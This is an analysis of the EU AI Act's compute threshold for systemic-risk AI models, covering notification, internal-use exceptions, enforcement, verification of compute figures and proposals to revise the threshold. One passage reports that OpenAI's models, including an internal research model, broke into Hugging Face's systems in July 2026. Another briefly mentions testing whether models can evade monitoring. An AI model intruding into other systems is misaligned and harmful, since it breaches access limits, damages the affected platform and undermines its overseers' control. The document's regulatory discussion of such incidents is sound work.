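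In principle, a provider could also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The Commission gives no example of a successful argument of this kind, and it rejects the most obvious one, that existing or planned safeguards remove the risk. In its view, the provider must still continuously assess and reduce that risk. If safeguards were a defence, a provider could avoid the duty to maintain them by promising that they would work.

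Presenting arguments doesn't suspend the safety duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

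Even after the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the provider learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Suppose the Commission accepted that Model X was well behind the leading models, and the developer then doubled the amount of reinforcement learning. That would probably be a substantial change, and the Commission could reverse its decision.

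### Research models and models kept in-house

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion could rule out any notification before release, since every model is in development until then. Article 52(1) and recital 112 would then make little sense, because both provide for notification while a model is still in training.

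One way to reconcile the provisions is to look at the developer's plans. In Section 5.3 of the guidelines, which covers the transition in August 2025, the Commission expected notices from providers that were training or planning systemic-risk models "with a view to" placing them on the market. On this approach, the developer of Model X has to notify before pre-training because it intends to sell the model, while a university training the same model purely for an experiment would not have to. The guidelines don't specify what happens if a research project becomes a product, but the two-week period would most naturally start when the developer decides to release the model.

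It is harder to tell whether a model has been placed on the market when a company uses it only internally. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the Union, which suggests that someone outside the company receives it. The Commission reads the term more widely. It includes models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others and, in Section 3.1.2, models used in internal processes that affect the rights of people in the Union. If Model X's developer kept the model in-house but used it to answer customers' requests, the model would count as placed on the market.

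This question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models and that companies can't assume it doesn't. Andrš considers the question especially important because companies increasingly use unreleased AI systems to develop new ones.

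Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the Act has a structural gap for models still in internal testing, because the duties depend on placing a model on the market. It acknowledges that the text leaves room for interpretation, and attributes the gap to legislators thinking of models as finished and static.

Both readings have support in the Act. The definition of placing on the market favours Huxiu's, and the Commission's wider reading isn't binding. But recital 97 exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, and under the same recital systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. How a company uses a model is therefore likely to matter more than whether it has announced it. A model that researchers only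 test has a good claim to the research exception, but one that writes the code behind a commercial service has a much weaker claim. It is unclear whether a model that only helps to train its successor would qualify.

An internal model may also be an early version of a later product. Because the Commission treats all stages of development as the same model, the safety duties could then cover internal testing before the release. To apply this to the Hugging Face incident, a regulator would need to know how the research model relates to the models OpenAI sells.

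The Commission hasn't settled the matter in its public statements. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about the incidents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. But the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, and much of the legal question depends on that.

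### Enforcement since August 2026

A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52, such as accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments, since 2 August 2025, and to impose fines since 2 August 2026. If it learns of a model that the provider did not report, it can also classify that model as one with systemic risk. The safety duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

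The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the AI Office must already have had a view on which companies these were.

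Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. She didn't list training compute as a topic. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but none of the three immediately replied to Euractiv. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

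Little is public about the notifications. The Commission says the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, but it doesn't name the models. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but no list appears to be available as of early December 2026. The Commission must also keep providers' confidential information secret, so a disagreement over a compute figure could arise and be settled without becoming public.

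The AI Office may also lack the staff to examine many figures closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Can outsiders check the figure?

Outsiders can check a reported total only roughly. If a provider publishes its parameter and token counts, anyone can repeat the multiplication, but the result is only as reliable as those counts. The AI Office can demand hardware and energy records and compare the estimates they produce. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but concede that this method can't detect fraudulent records. Cloud companies' billing data would be more independent, but it gives only an upper limit,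 and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU relies on self-reported figures that it has no independent technical means of verifying. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Employees can use the AI Office's new whistleblower tool to report that figures are false, which may be the best chance of exposing a deliberate lie. None of the outside estimates could reliably distinguish a total of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Model X from one of 1.1 × 10^25, because the difference lies in rollouts that only the developer has logged.

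## Does the total still identify the most capable models?

The 10^25 threshold probably still covers most of the leading models, but a model's compute total is a weaker guide to its capabilities than it was when legislators chose the threshold. Training methods have improved quickly, and some of the compute that makes a model perform well is now used after training, which the Act doesn't count.

### Why legislators could rely on compute

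Scaling laws and history both support using compute as a proxy for capability. Developers increased the training compute of their largest models by about eight orders of magnitude in a decade, and language models became far more capable over the same period. But compute predicts performance on the tasks people use models for less well than it predicts how well models predict text. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average scores over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict the score on any single task. This is a drawback for a rule about systemic risk, because a regulator may worry more about one ability, such as finding security flaws, than about the average.

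Compute also has the practical advantage that a provider can estimate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark needs a model to test. Erben and colleagues concede that compute is an imperfect proxy but think other measures do worse on this and similar requirements.

The third argument is that a rule based on compute mostly affects companies that can afford large training runs, and spares small developers. With the chip speed and utilisation assumed for Model X, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips, or $14 million at $2 an hour. That is still a lot for a university or a start-up, so the threshold still separates small developers from large ones, but it is no longer an exceptional investment for the leading companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh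 You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the 2026 rate, $14 million is about three hours of spending.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories use loss to help decide when to slow down.

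The same article stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress (improvements in how developers design and train models), which had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

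The disclosure is a bigger problem for American rules than for the EU's. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, so they could miss leading models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still be at five times the EU threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's current figure.

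Less reassuringly, nobody outside Anthropic knows how far below 10^26 FLOP these models are, because the company hasn't published figures for individual models. A leading model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the EU threshold of 10^25, but if it used only 1.2 × 10^25, a slightly more efficient successor could be just as capable and fall outside the presumption.

The statement also covers only "most" models. A reply to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26. The post reports, second-hand, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the figure also includes synthetic data generation, which the Commission's guidelines count if the data stays private, so some of the EU totals could be higher than Anthropic's own figures.

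Kaplan's comparison of models shows that a single measure, such as pretraining loss, can be a poor guide to capability. Anthropic scores models with the AECI, its internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

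These results are stronger evidence against loss as a measure of capability than against the EU's total. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses that stage entirely, while cumulative training compute includes the stage's updates and probably its rollouts. But the total counts every FLOP equally. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model more than a FLOP of pre-training does, two models with the same total can still differ widely in what they can do.

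Epoch AI's estimates suggest how far a model's performance can differ from what its training compute would predict. When a developer doesn't disclose enough about a language model, Epoch AI infers the training compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

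### How fast efficiency is improving

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. If that rate had held since the Act entered into force in August 2024, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need only about 1.5 × 10^23 by December 2026, barely above the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

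This extrapolation probably goes too far. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A gain measured on the largest models therefore can't simply be applied to a model a hundred times smaller.

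Even a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would not by itself make the EU threshold too high. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and a model that matches the leaders of 2024 isn't close to those of late 2026. The relevant measure is therefore the compute needed to keep up with the current leaders. Developers have generally used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to save compute, so frontier totals kept rising for years while efficiency improved. The threshold is too high only if a developer reaches the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure makes that more plausible but doesn't show that it has happened.

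### Compute spent on answering users

The total covers only training, so the forward passes that a finished model runs for its users don't count. Leaving this compute out mattered little when developers got most of their gains from pre-training. Reasoning models have changed that, because they often do better when they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. A developer can also have a model make many attempts at a problem and choose the best one, or let it use tools and correct its mistakes.

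Model X uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, while one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much. The second answer may solve a problem that the first gets wrong, but Model X's cumulative training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. These models combine more reinforcement learning, which counts toward the total, with longer answers, which don't. It is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from the longer answers, because the training teaches the models to make good use of the extra time.

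Adding up all the compute a model uses in operation wouldn't solve the problem, because a popular model accumulates compute faster than an unpopular one of the same ability. Model X would match its training total after processing about 27 trillion tokens for customers. Compute per answer would be more informative, but the customer often chooses it, and it can change from one request to the next. Regulators would do better to test the model with a generous budget for reasoning and tools, although they can do this only once the model exists.

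### How many models are over the threshold?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The list runs only to about mid-2025 (it includes Grok 3 but not Grok 4), so the number by December 2026 must be higher.

The list is also not a list of systemic-risk models. Some of the models may never have been on the EU market, and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI doesn't apply the Commission's counting rules, so some models it estimates to be below the threshold could exceed it once private synthetic data and rollouts are counted. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources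 that they are probably above 10^25. The threshold is therefore hardest for outsiders to apply to some of the strongest models on the list.

Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 across the three dates. Epoch AI's count of 33, or 55 with the uncertain cases, is near the bottom of that range. This is a weak test of the forecasts because they used Epoch AI's own data and the highest values are for later dates. Still, the count would have had to grow sixtyfold from 33 in little more than a year to reach 2,007, which seems very unlikely when few companies can train at this scale.

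*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a narrower range of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from research on these counts that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time.

Many of the models above the threshold will be old. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the presumption does not expire. The provider of an outdated model can try to rebut it, but the AI Office would spend more and more time on such cases and learn little about new risks.

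### Can the Commission change the number?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act is faster than new legislation, but the Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

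The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware, however, makes each FLOP cheaper, so more companies can pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission first has to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to identify the leading models of the day has to follow the compute those models use. That compute rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, but may be rising more slowly now if Anthropic's experience is typical.

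The European Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold as of early December 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) explains that the deadline for standalone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for systems that serve as safety components moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

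### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a capable model with a low total under Article 51(1)(b). Compute is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, and several of the others make up for its weaknesses. The Commission can consider benchmark results, how well a model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use, so it can take account of abilities that depend on long reasoning or on software around the model. The annex also covers the kinds of input and output the model handles and its reach in the internal market. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A popular model could meet that criterion even if its training took relatively little compute.

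However, designation is slower than the presumption. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission before training, but nobody has to report a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP that turns out to match the most capable models. The Commission or the scientific panel has to notice it, probably after release, and then make the case for designating it. For an open-weight model, that may be too late for some safeguards, since anyone could already have downloaded it.

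The scientific panel's alerts can prompt a designation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel now has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. The Commission hasn't published its list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can't tell whether it has designated any.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed reviewing the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and the evidence on algorithmic efficiency twice a year.

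With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, each review would have to allow for compute to roughly double before the next one. Training runs take two to six months, so a change to the threshold could take effect while a developer was halfway through a run. The experts therefore suggested that regulators publish non-binding projections of the future threshold.

The 10^26 threshold has become a poor way to identify the most capable models. Of the 25 models with an Epoch AI estimate, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above it, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below 10^26, the higher threshold would remove the presumption from some of the models it was meant to single out. The Commission could still designate them, but it would then be relying on an exception to cover the main cases.

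Erben and colleagues also considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Based on Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would adjust automatically, but one unusually large run could release several efficient competitors from the presumption. The experts add that companies might time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

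The case for a lower threshold depends on how fast efficiency is growing. Erben and colleagues assumed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, and warned that the threshold might have to come down if that changed. Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold growth in efficiency is above the four- to fivefold growth in compute, and Kaplan's account also suggests that efficiency is growing faster. Both rates are uncertain, though, and the experts themselves called the measurement of efficiency highly uncertain.

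A lower threshold would also cover many models that are no longer considered advanced. At 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B, and also Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and came out in April 2024. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need a further condition, such as a development date, to exclude old models. They would lower the threshold only if other tools, presumably including designation, had failed.

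On current evidence, keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP seems better than raising or lowering it. Leading models trained with somewhat less compute would still exceed it, and the number of models above it looks manageable. That judgement could change quickly if a developer showed that it had trained a leading model with less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Adding tests of capability

Article 51(1)(a) already makes capability the legal standard and mentions benchmarks, so the Commission could add tests without changing the structure of the Act. The Joint Research Centre's collection of expert studies includes a separate proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities.

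Anthropic's plan for pacing AI development has a different purpose but is a useful example. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with an overall capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

Kaplan prefers the capability index to loss partly because it is harder to manipulate. A developer can make its model's loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for instance by changing how training ends, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To lower its score on a broad index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, since each measures loss on its own data.

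An index also has problems. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A regulator would have to specify how long a model may reason, which tools it gets and how many attempts count. It would also have to keep updating the threshold, because the legal standard changes as the best models improve. In Anthropic's data, the best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3. The Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and it is unclear whether a model that only its developer has tested should set the standard for others.

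Tests also come too late to replace the compute total. A provider has to decide before pre-training whether to notify the Commission, when there is no model to test. Compute could remain the first filter, and tests after pre-training and again before release could correct its errors. For Model X, which is only 10% over the threshold, the test results would be much better evidence of high-impact capabilities than the compute total.
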